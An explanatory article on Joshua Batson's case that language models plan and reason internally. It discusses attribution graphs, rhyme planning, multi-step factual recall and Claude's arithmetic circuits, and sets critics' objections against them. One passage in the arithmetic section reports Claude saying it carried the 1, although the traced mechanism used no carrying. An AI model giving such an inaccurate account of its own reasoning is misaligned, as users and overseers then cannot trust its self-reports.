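# Joshua Batson on whether language models reason or merely predict text

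## What Batson disputes, and how his team looks inside a model

Joshua Batson is a mathematician at Anthropic who studies what happens inside large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as the company's own Claude. He disputes the view that these models only predict which word is likely to come next, and that talk of reasoning or planning misdescribes them. Batson thinks this view is right about how the models learn and how they write, but wrong about what goes on in between. His evidence comes mostly from two papers his team published in March 2025, both with him as corresponding author.

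Batson has a PhD from MIT and spent seven years in biology before joining Anthropic, part of it on genomics and computational microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research institute. He did the computing, and said in *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, that colleagues sent him back to his desk after he left bacteria in a fridge for two weeks. At Anthropic he leads the work on circuits, the chains of internal parts that together produce a behaviour. Anthropic sells Claude, so Batson is talking about his employer's product. Outsiders can try his team's method on openly available models, but they cannot rerun the experiments on Claude itself.

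### What "it just predicts the next word" can mean

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Batson explained this process in Frazier, Batson and Patja (2025), *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works*, an episode of the Lawfare podcast. The program turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and runs the lists through a neural network, a large web of simple units that add, multiply and pass on their results. The network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program adds a high-scoring token to the text and repeats the process. Each run is called a forward pass. The network alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, which process the information at each position.

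"It just predicts the next word" can describe how a model was trained, which was by repeatedly guessing the next token of existing text. It can also describe the model's output, which is a set of scores for one next token, whatever happens inside the model. A third, more dismissive reading is about mechanism, and holds that the model does nothing internally beyond picking a word that plausibly follows the words before it.

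Batson accepts the claim about training. He told Frazier and colleagues that training amounts to asking the model for the next word again and again. He gave the example of a text that mentions an event in 1971 and then something that happened 17 years later, where the next token is the year. To guess it well, the model has to add the two numbers without a scratch pad.

Companies first train language models to predict the next token, then train them further. Batson has described how this later stage turns a general simulator of text into an assistant that will admit ignorance. The LessWrong post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* quotes a Hacker News commenter who objected that no model the public uses today trains on next-token prediction. That claim goes too far, because the later stage builds on next-token training.

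He accepts the claim about output too. In spring 2025 he gave a guest lecture, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, to CS25, Stanford's class on transformers, the network design behind current language models. Batson said in the lecture that a chatbot is "saying one word at a time by just predicting the next word". But he rejects the inference from this output to the mechanism that produces it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, makes the same distinction, saying that models learn to output one word at a time but may think much further ahead to do it.

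Batson also gave an even more deflating description, in which the model turns words into numbers, multiplies some matrices and applies simple functions, and "it's just math all the way through". He called this true but unsatisfying, because it doesn't help anyone reason about which behaviours a model should or shouldn't be capable of. Describing a model's output as next-word prediction has the same problem. The description fits good and bad models equally well, whether they memorised an answer or worked it out.

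At Stanford, Batson used image generators to explain why the difference matters even when the answers are right. Older generators drew hands with too many fingers. Newer ones draw five, but nobody fixed the problem by finding out why the extra fingers appeared. Batson worries that training may likewise have only suppressed a language model's visible mistakes, without teaching it anything deep and true. The mistakes would then survive at the edge of the model's abilities, where people have stopped checking. The model would behave the same on ordinary questions in either case.

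### The statements he rejected at Stanford

Early in the lecture, Batson put up three statements about language models: they only match patterns to similar examples in their training data, they use only shallow, simple heuristics (rules of thumb that usually give the right answer), and they work one word at a time, with each word a fresh "eruption of spontaneity".

Batson disputed the view that models just match patterns, citing his team's finding that they learn abstract representations and combine them. He responded to the claim that they rely on shallow heuristics by pointing to complex computations, many of them running in parallel. He also rejected the idea that models work one word at a time, saying that they plan many tokens ahead. His main example was a rhyming couplet whose last word was active inside Claude before the model began the second line.

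Rather than call the statements false, he said they fall somewhere between myths, things that are out of date, and things that are "true if you interpret them in one way philosophically but missing the point". He did not say which reading he had in mind, but it is easy to supply one for pattern matching. If a pattern can be as abstract as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", then nearly every learned skill is pattern matching, including most of what children learn at school, and the statement is true but rules nothing out.

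In rejecting the heuristics statement, Batson is denying that the heuristics are shallow and that they are all there is. He can't be denying that the models run on heuristics, because he has spoken of how well they work. When the host of What's Your Problem? asked what the work had taught him about natural intelligence, he answered that it had given him "a lot of respect for the power of heuristics". He had expected models to need really good reasoning, but what they did seemed more like recognising structures, or "catching the vibe of a thing". He wondered how much of his own thinking, including mathematics, works that way.

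Each of the statements contains an "only" or a "just", so a single clear counterexample is enough to refute it. A model that plans one line of verse does not merely improvise, but that example doesn't show how often it plans anything else.

### The comparison with evolution

In August 2025 Anthropic released a video discussion, "Interpretability: Understanding how AI models think", in which Batson and his colleagues Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen discussed why a system that learned by guessing words would end up doing anything more. digifella's *Anthropic Discussion about how LLM think* (2026), a written summary, sorts the remarks by speaker. Batson explained that nobody gives a model a list of rules such as replying "hi" to "hi". Training feeds it data and adjusts its parts until it predicts better. Lindsey compared this to human evolution, which shaped people to survive and reproduce,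 although people don't think of themselves in those terms. In the same way, he said, a model under pressure to predict the next word can develop intermediate goals and abstractions of its own. A second summary, *Interpretability*, also credits Lindsey with saying that the model does not necessarily think of itself as trying to predict the next word.

At Stanford, Batson said that interpretability is to trained networks what biology is to evolved organisms, and that people should think of models as "grown, not built". In his analogy, the network's design is a scaffold, the data are nutrients, and the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is the sun. On What's Your Problem? he stressed that models are messy. He said a model will usually still work after random parts are removed, a redundancy that reminded him of living things.

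The comparison is widely accepted in the field. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which shares its title with the lecture, opens with it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has criticised Anthropic's approach, also used it in his interview with Wiblin.

The analogy with evolution supports the fairly modest conclusion that a simple goal can produce intricate machinery, so knowing the goal doesn't settle what the machinery is. It cannot show that any given model contains intricate machinery, since evolution produced sponges as well as mathematicians. Researchers have to look inside Claude to find out what training produced there.

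### From neurons to a map of causes

Most neurons in a language model, the simple units that make up the network, don't have a readable job, although researchers hoped each one would. Batson showed the Stanford class a neuron that responded to code, some Chinese, some mathematics and a passage about hemlock and Socrates. One suspected reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons.

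His team therefore looks for features, patterns of activity across many neurons that tend to appear with one recognisable property. The search relies on a guess that only a few features are active at any moment. In 2024 the team extracted about 30 million of them from the middle layer of an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was English text, a translation, a photograph or a mention of driving from San Francisco to Marin. Another responded to bugs in code. When the researchers suppressed it, the model behaved as though the code had no bug, and when they switched it on for bug-free code, the model produced an error report.

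Batson found a list of features somewhat unsatisfying because it shows what the model represents at one point in its computation, but not how the model got there or what it does next.

To connect the features, the team built a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for part of the original. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, call the new component a cross-layer transcoder. It takes over the work of the MLPs. Write *x* for the numbers that enter layer *ℓ* and *y* for what the original MLP in that layer puts out. The features at that layer then have activities

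$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

where *W* is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero, so that most features stay off. A feature can write to its own layer and to every later one, so the stand-in's imitation of the MLP output adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

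Training reduces the squared difference between the imitation and the real output, plus a penalty for using many features at once. The largest version built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features across all layers.

The team tested how well stand-ins imitate a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts where that model predicted the next token correctly but without great confidence. The best stand-in picked the same token half the time. That is not accurate enough to trace anything, so the researchers make two corrections for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original's own run and hold them fixed, and they add an error term wherever the stand-in falls short. The outputs then match exactly, though partly by construction. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where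 the two agree at that point but may diverge a little way off. They warn that identical outputs do not guarantee identical mechanisms.

The researchers use the repaired stand-in to draw an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others on that one prompt. Because they have frozen the attention patterns, the direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. They trace backwards from the output token, dropping nodes that contributed little. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. They then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

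In a small example, Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features for producing that word's first letter in the right position, and all three meet at a feature for producing "DAG".

Such a graph is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or add features in the original model during a forward pass and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, replacing features for Texas with features for California changed an answer from Austin to Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the results. In one case that Batson described at Stanford, the team suppressed a group of features by twice their original activation,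 which he said is often necessary, probably because the model has redundant routes to the same answer.

### How far the microscope can see

A member of the Stanford audience asked whether the team had hand-picked its examples. Batson estimated that they can see "some non-trivial part of what's going on" for about 40% of the prompts they try. In the paper, Lindsey and colleagues gave a lower figure, reporting satisfying insight for about a quarter. The two figures needn't conflict, since a non-trivial part is an easier standard than satisfying insight, but by either standard the method fails on most prompts. The published cases are the successes, which Lindsey and colleagues call existence proofs. They acknowledge that these cases are a biased sample and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The prompts were also short, and Anthropic estimated that understanding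 the circuits behind a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work.

The error terms stand for computation that nobody can interpret. Attention is a bigger gap, because the graphs show what information moved between positions in the text but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no visible influence, and the researchers suspect that its real contribution runs through attention, where they can't trace it. At Stanford, Batson said he would not be surprised if attention often chooses which strategy the model uses while the MLPs carry it out, and in that case "we would be totally blind". That would be an awkward gap in an argument about reasoning, because choosing how to tackle a problem is a large part of what people mean by the word.

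Nanda made a more basic objection in MIT Technology Review in January 2026, arguing that with this method Anthropic learns about the stand-in and not about the model that people use. The LessWrong post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* offers evidence for this worry from a toy network whose true workings the researchers knew in advance. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the penalty for using many features encouraged the rewrite. An error of that sort would make Claude look shallower than it is, which would not help Batson's case. Errors can also make it look deeper because, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge, a chain of influence in the graph may not exist in the underlying model.

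Batson answers that the interventions take place "in the base model, not in our complicated replacement model". The team uses the stand-in to choose what to change, then makes the change in the real Claude and observes the result. This meets the objection in cases where the team has run the test and the model's output changed as predicted. For example, adding the stand-in's features for California made Claude produce the capital of California. If those features had nothing to do with Claude's own workings, adding them should have produced gibberish or had little effect. Ameisen and colleagues report that such tests broadly agree with the graphs across prompts, with some deviations.

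Testing a graph by altering features doesn't answer Nanda's objection everywhere. Some of the agreement between the test and the graph is automatic, because the technique holds activity at the altered values up to a chosen layer, and direct effects before that point have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the final output. Even a clean change in output shows only that these features can steer the answer, not that the graph has found every route to it or that the intermediate links are right in detail. Most of the time the method yields no readable graph, so there is no hypothesis to test. Nanda's objection is therefore weak against the best-tested individual findings but much stronger against general statements about how Claude works.

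Better tools might close some of these gaps without explaining why training on text produces such structures in the first place, which is the question behind the evolution comparison. In the abstract of *Interpretability*, a talk dated 31 August 2026, Batson (2026) wrote that his team had found plenty of "biological" and even "psychological" phenomena in trained networks and had traced some of them to specific vectors and matrices. But he wrote that "we lack a strong theory" of what in the data, the model and the optimisation gives rise to them. He offered mathematicians a set of open problems, hoping to move the field from what he called artisanal analysis towards a science of emergence.

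## Whether the model plans beyond the next word

Batson's main evidence that a model plans beyond the next word is a couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed. His team gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The second line of a couplet has to make sense and rhyme with the first. The model planned its rhyme before reaching the end of the line, but Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise, writing sensible words and looking for a rhyme only at the last one. They thought that features for the rhyme and features for the subject matter would meet at that word and jointly favour "rabbit". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that the result surprised the team. Batson has said that he too expected improvisation and was wrong, and he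 told MIT Technology Review in March 2025 that the planning in poems had amazed him.

### The rabbit at the line break

When the researchers traced "rabbit" backwards, much of the circuit led to the newline token, the character that separates the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" at the end of the first line activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then helped to produce the word at the end of that line. In The New Yorker, Batson compared the model to a hiker who mails supplies ahead.

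His argument that this is planning has three premises:

1. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break.
2. Those features influence the words in between.
3. Changing the features changes the ending. When the team suppresses "rabbit", the line ends in "habit", and when it injects "green", the line ends in "green".

If all of this holds, the model has a target and writes towards it.

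Activity at the line break is weak evidence of planning by itself. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, and so on. An observer could probably read its future outputs from its internal activity, but the task needs no planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require two kinds of causal evidence. The internal representation must cause the later word, which they call forward planning, and must also shape the preceding words so that they lead up to that word, which they call backward planning.

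The case for planning therefore depends mostly on the claim about the words in between. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues traced what led the model to write "like" in the second line. The "rabbit" features on the newline promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit".

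The researchers also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token after another. The ending changed only when they did this at the newline. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, Claude normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither injected word rhymes with "light", so the injected target overrode the rhyme.

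The 70% measures how often Claude writes towards a word that researchers inserted, not the share of poems that Claude plans. It is less clear how often Claude picks a target word unaided. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it investigated. In the rest, either the replacement model missed the features or Claude wasn't planning, and the researchers can't tell which.

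Another weakness of injection is that a model might follow a planted target even if it doesn't ordinarily set its own. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence because it removes something Claude had produced itself, and the new line led naturally to the other candidate. But the detailed work on intermediate words covers only this couplet.

The model also planned only a short way ahead, with about six tokens between the line break and "rabbit". Batson has called the couplet a tiny, silly example and an opening shot, which seems right. He has also described a case that counts against planning, in which a model produced a word before any feature for its concept was active.

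### Planning as part of good prediction

Someone who holds that models just predict the next word can fairly reply that predicting rhymed text well involves planning. The people who wrote the verse in the training data often knew how a line would end. If a poet wrote "like a" to set up "rabbit", then a model that anticipates "rabbit" will predict "like a" better.

Batson can accept this reply because it concedes that the model plans. Someone who explains the planning as a product of prediction can't also cite prediction as a reason to deny that planning happens. The couplet adds detail to the account of the model as a predictor and refutes only the claim that it improvises every word.

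Evidence of planning also comes from ordinary sentences, not just verse. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". They used five open models from the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold helped in cases where a model had failed. The model's only task here is to predict the next word, and representing the word after that improves its prediction.

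Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why training might produce less planning than expected. In ordinary next-token training, the model always continues from the real text rather than from its own output. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and favours "a", the next word in the text is still "an", so the model doesn't have to continue from its mistake. They suspect that models that learn from the consequences of their own outputs, as in some reinforcement learning, face more pressure to plan.

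### Other models, from improvisation to planning

Since outsiders can't rerun the experiment on Claude, researchers have looked for the same behaviour in open models, with very mixed results.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later word and if suppressing it early removed that word and changed both the next word and at least one word in between. No feature met these conditions at any point in the line. Features for speech sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined to favour "habit", but the features pointing to "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote it. Batson's team had expected Claude to work this way.

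The same small model did plan ahead when writing some computer code. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python exercises that the model could solve and classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They left the rest unclassified, often because the later word was already in the prompt or the intervention made the output nonsense. In one exercise, the program had to sort pairs by their second element. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature already pointed to the "1" that would pick out that element eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never sorted by the right element.

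The researchers found no clear rule for when the model planned. An earlier version, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning exercises. It sometimes planned towards the wrong token, so planning does not guarantee a correct answer.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much broader conclusion. After testing 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, they called implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Nanda, who has criticised Anthropic's use of a stand-in, is a co-author. The team averaged a model's activity over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at the end of a new first line. This usually changed the second line's rhyme to the new sound, and could change earlier words in that line too. One model had followed a line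 ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the activity shifted towards "-ight" rhymes, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

A change of rhyme doesn't show that a model had a target while it wrote the line. The intervention may only change the sound the model retrieves at the end, as editing the first line would. To test this further, Maar and colleagues took second lines the models had written, removed the last word and the whole first line, and asked the same model to finish what was left. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line already favoured that rhyme.

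Hanna and Ameisen were less convinced when they studied couplets in Qwen-3. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the intended new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had. Near the end of the second line, features that track the approaching line end became active, and the models used attention to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. The models were therefore mostly improvising and retrieving the rhyme late. There were exceptions in set phrases such as "in the night", where a feature for "night" was active a few words early. Ameisen also worked on the original couplet study, so this result doesn't come from opponents of that work.

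Comparing larger models helps explain the disagreement. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the newline, and it succeeded in the largest model of each family. They then replaced that activity with activity from a first line with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly changed its rhyme in response, doing so in 63% of samples at the best layer. The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

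In Gemma-3-27B, the influence on the rhyme moved from the last word to the newline about halfway through the network. Five attention heads, the units that make up the attention layers, accounted for about 90% of the effect of replacing the activity at the newline. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for these interventions, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast with the other models is large. The contrast is also a reason for caution about the first premise of Batson's argument, because most of the largest models had readable information about the rhyme at the line break but made no detectable use of it there.

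Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, made the most direct attempt to extend the newline experiment, using four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin injected a rhyme word at the newline and let the models write the whole line, producing 8,640 lines across all conditions. In one Gemma setup, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, while the rhyme at the end of the line did not change. One typical line began with the injected word "Around" and still ended in "out", matching the poem's rhyme.

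These experiments depend on finding the right features, and Jacopin used a different method from Anthropic's to find them, so Jacopin also ran a test on Gemma 2 2B that used no features. The test copied all of the model's activity at the newline from a second poem, which was identical except that its third line ended in a word with a different rhyme. The line the model then wrote took the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without this change, a difference that chance could explain. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on where the Claude finding applies, not as a refutation. That seems right, given that these models are much smaller than Claude.

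Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't use its newline information and a Gemma model less than half as large did. Some of the conflict also arises because the teams define a plan differently. Carrying a rhyme sound forward is common, but there is much less evidence that models pick a word at the line break and build the line around it. The couplet work supports Batson's claim about planning many tokens ahead for Claude in some poems, but the claim is too strong as a general description of language models.

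### The J-lens and a planned "fight"

In July 2026 Anthropic published further evidence from newer versions of Claude, using a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It picks out words that a model is disposed to say, either immediately or later. The paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, defines it through the average effect of a small change inside the model:

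$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity. The fraction measures how much a small change at layer *ℓ* and token *t* shifts the activity in the final layer, at the same token or any later one. The researchers average this over positions and a thousand texts. They then multiply the model's current activity by this average and apply the model's last step for scoring tokens, which gives a ranked list of words. Averaging separates a general readiness to output a word from a pattern's effect in one text.

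The method needs no replacement model, so it is a useful check on the earlier work. The researchers gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night," and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Claude then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light" and left the rest of the activity unchanged, Claude ended the line with "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed as well.

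This supports the premise that a planned word influences the words before it, now in a second Claude model and with a different tool. The effect is small, though. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that after such a swap "the whole line changes", but the example in the paper shows a change in the last two words. The researchers also made the swap at every token, so this experiment, unlike the Haiku one, doesn't show that the newline alone held the plan.

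Anthropic also tried removing the most active J-lens patterns throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently, but its rhyming poetry was worse than that of a much smaller, intact model. This could be because the removal disrupted planning, but removing the words a model is most disposed to say could also spoil a rhyme chosen at the last moment. The swap from "fight" to "light" is better evidence of planning because it changed a word that came before the rhyme.

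Heaven (2026), in MIT Technology Review, described the tool as uncovering this hidden activity inside Claude Opus 4.6. The paper uses that model in some analyses, but its default is the older Sonnet 4.5, and it names no other model for the couplet. The paper's other examples include intermediate results in arithmetic.

Heaven asked Tom McGrath, chief scientist at Goodfire, for an outside view. Goodfire also builds tools for looking inside language models. McGrath called the work "very good and interesting" and said that a running model is "not only trying to predict the next token" but also computing things that may help with later ones. On this view, which is close to Batson's, looking ahead is part of how a good predictor works.

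McGrath also warned that something may be present in the model even if the J-lens doesn't show it. He compared the tool to an X-ray, whereas people want the device from Star Trek that shows everything. The basic version of the lens detects only single tokens, so it can miss a plan that takes several tokens to express. If the lens shows no rhyme word at the start of a line, the model may be improvising, or it may have a plan in a form the lens can't detect.

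## Whether the model recalls answers or works them out

Critics use the label "stochastic parrot" for systems that recombine language from their training data. In a May 2025 Lawfare interview, Batson treated the label as a claim about memory and left aside the separate argument about meaning. He took the claim to be that a model is "a big noisy copy of its training data" and gets a question right because it has seen the answer before.

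Batson told Frazier and colleagues that asking a model questions can't show whether it recalls answers or works them out, since both kinds of answer look the same. At Stanford he added that test questions often end up in training data, so a model may score well because it was trained on the answers.

In a reply to the Anthropic research, the economist Brad DeLong points out that models can't be copying whole passages most of the time. DeLong (2025) writes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* that, quotations and clichés aside, there is less than one chance in a thousand that anyone has written a given string of twenty words before. He still thinks that models return a stored continuation where they have one and interpolate everywhere else. The dispute is therefore mostly about what a model does when it has no stored text.

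### From Dallas to Austin

In Batson's simplest example, his team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model added "Austin". A person would think of Texas and then of its capital. Claude might do the same, or it might have read a similar sentence and stored the ending.

In the attribution graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, some of which also respond to Texan politics and others to phrases like "everything's bigger in Texas". The word "capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital city. Together with the Texas features, these activate features for saying "Austin". The Texas features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through the "capital" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes two genuine steps here, alongside some "shortcut" reasoning.

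They tested this by suppressing groups of features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

The researchers also kept the prompt the same and replaced only the Texas features. When they substituted California features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. Batson told the Stanford class that features for Georgia produced Atlanta and features for the Byzantine Empire produced Constantinople. Places that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

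An online viewer suggested a simpler explanation, that plain statistics would produce "Austin" because these words often occur together on the internet. Batson replied that Houston also occurs with Dallas in the training data, yet the model doesn't output "Houston", so it must be using "capital" as well as "Dallas".

This rules out an association with Dallas alone, but "capital" and "Dallas" together might still lead the model to "Austin" without it first identifying the state. Batson conceded this possibility. He said that the model also completes "the capital of Dallas is" with "Austin", and that some links in the graph were weak, which suggested that having the two words close together might be enough.

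The concession makes the example poor evidence that Claude follows the grammar of the question, because Claude can apparently answer without the words "the state containing". But the concession doesn't show that Claude skips Texas, since Claude could also go through Texas to get from "the capital of Dallas" to Austin.

The swaps are better evidence on that point. The prompt still contains "Dallas" and "capital", and the frequency with which those words occur together wouldn't favour Sacramento, let alone Constantinople. The model must represent the state separately from the words of the prompt, and a later step must use whichever state is represented. Batson similarly said it isn't clear how simple word-pair statistics would produce this separation.

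Claude has memorised the capital of Texas, as a sceptic could point out, but so have most people who can answer the question. The experiment counts against the idea that Claude stored the whole question with its answer. Even if we call the link from Texas to Austin an association between concepts, a system that combines such associations to answer a question is more than a noisy copy of its training data.

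Lindsey and colleagues found the same pattern with a medical question. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. Claude chose visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude chose decreased appetite instead, which fits disease of the bile system, another diagnosis it had represented. The researchers used textbook symptoms for this example. They write that the model often seems to use many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

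*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, concluded that Haiku and "presumably other large language models" take reasoning steps without being prompted to. That was a lot to infer from one small model. Anthropic has since reported similar results in newer versions of Claude, using the J-lens. When Claude solved multi-step problems, the lens showed intermediate steps that Claude had not written down, and these steps affected its performance.

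### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude does not add two numbers from 0 to 99 by memorising every sum, although there are only 10,000 pairs and a large model could memorise them all. They ran every pair through Claude to see when each feature became active.

Claude works on 36 + 59 along several paths at once. On one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. This is a memorised addition table for single digits, like the one children learn. A second path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. Batson has also described a rougher path that only places the answer between about 50 and 150.

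Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the last digit and an estimate accurate to within about five are enough to determine that the answer is 95. This method doesn't require carrying, but when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1.

The team then looked for other text in which the "6 plus 9" feature was active, and found it in places with no plus sign. One example was a jumble of numbers that Batson couldn't make sense of until he gave it to Claude, which identified it as a table of astronomical measurements. The table listed when each observation started and ended, and the observations had gradually lengthened to just under 39 minutes. One started at minute 6, and the feature was active where the model had to predict its end time, minute 45.

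In another case, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Features for when the journal was founded fed into the addition features. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Memorising the year from other citations wouldn't explain why changing an addition feature changed the prediction.

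Claude can also use a sum without writing it. When it completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 push it toward writing 9, but they also pass the 9 on to the multiplication.

Batson takes the reuse as evidence that Claude has learned a general component, which it is "using all over the place". The evidence is good for the digit lookup, although Lindsey and colleagues describe only one test by intervention outside plain arithmetic, the journal example. They also don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the numbers to add, which may well be the harder part of the task.

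### A method or a bag of heuristics

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder drew a different conclusion from the same sum. In a video quoted in New Savanna's *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025), she called the circuit "a heuristic text-based approximation" and said that Claude was "free-associating numbers" until the right one fell into place. She is right that Claude estimates the size of the answer, but it also gets the last digit exactly, and combining the two gives an exact result. "Free-associating" also poorly describes a feature that does the same job in a table of minutes and in a citation.

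A more careful version of the heuristics reading predates the Anthropic papers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether models do arithmetic with a robust procedure, like the column addition taught in schools, or by memorising the answers. They studied four open models and concluded that the models did neither.

In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one was active because the result lay between 150 and 180, and another because it ended in 8. Each slightly raised the scores of the answers that fitted its rule, so together they raised the score of 158 the most. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

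This closely resembles what Batson's team found in Claude, where some features also narrow down the size of the answer and others fix its last digit. Both teams reject the idea that the model has simply stored the answers. They differ mainly in emphasis. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while Lindsey and colleagues describe steps that feed into one another and turn up in other tasks. Nikankin and colleagues tested only bare arithmetic prompts of the form "226 − 68 =", so their experiments couldn't have revealed whether the rules are reused in other tasks.

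Researchers are still studying how widely models share such parts. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compare arithmetic in symbols, text and code. They point out that models often solve one version of a problem and fail on an equivalent one. This may be because the model uses different circuits for the two versions, or the same circuit in a different state.

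Critics worry that a bag of heuristics will fail when a problem is new enough. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, made this argument in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025), a month before the Anthropic papers came out. She discusses a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. It tracked the board almost perfectly, but a group of students found that it seemed to do so with many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. Mitchell doubts that such a network could easily adapt to a larger board, and mentions arithmetic as another skill that probably relies on such rules.

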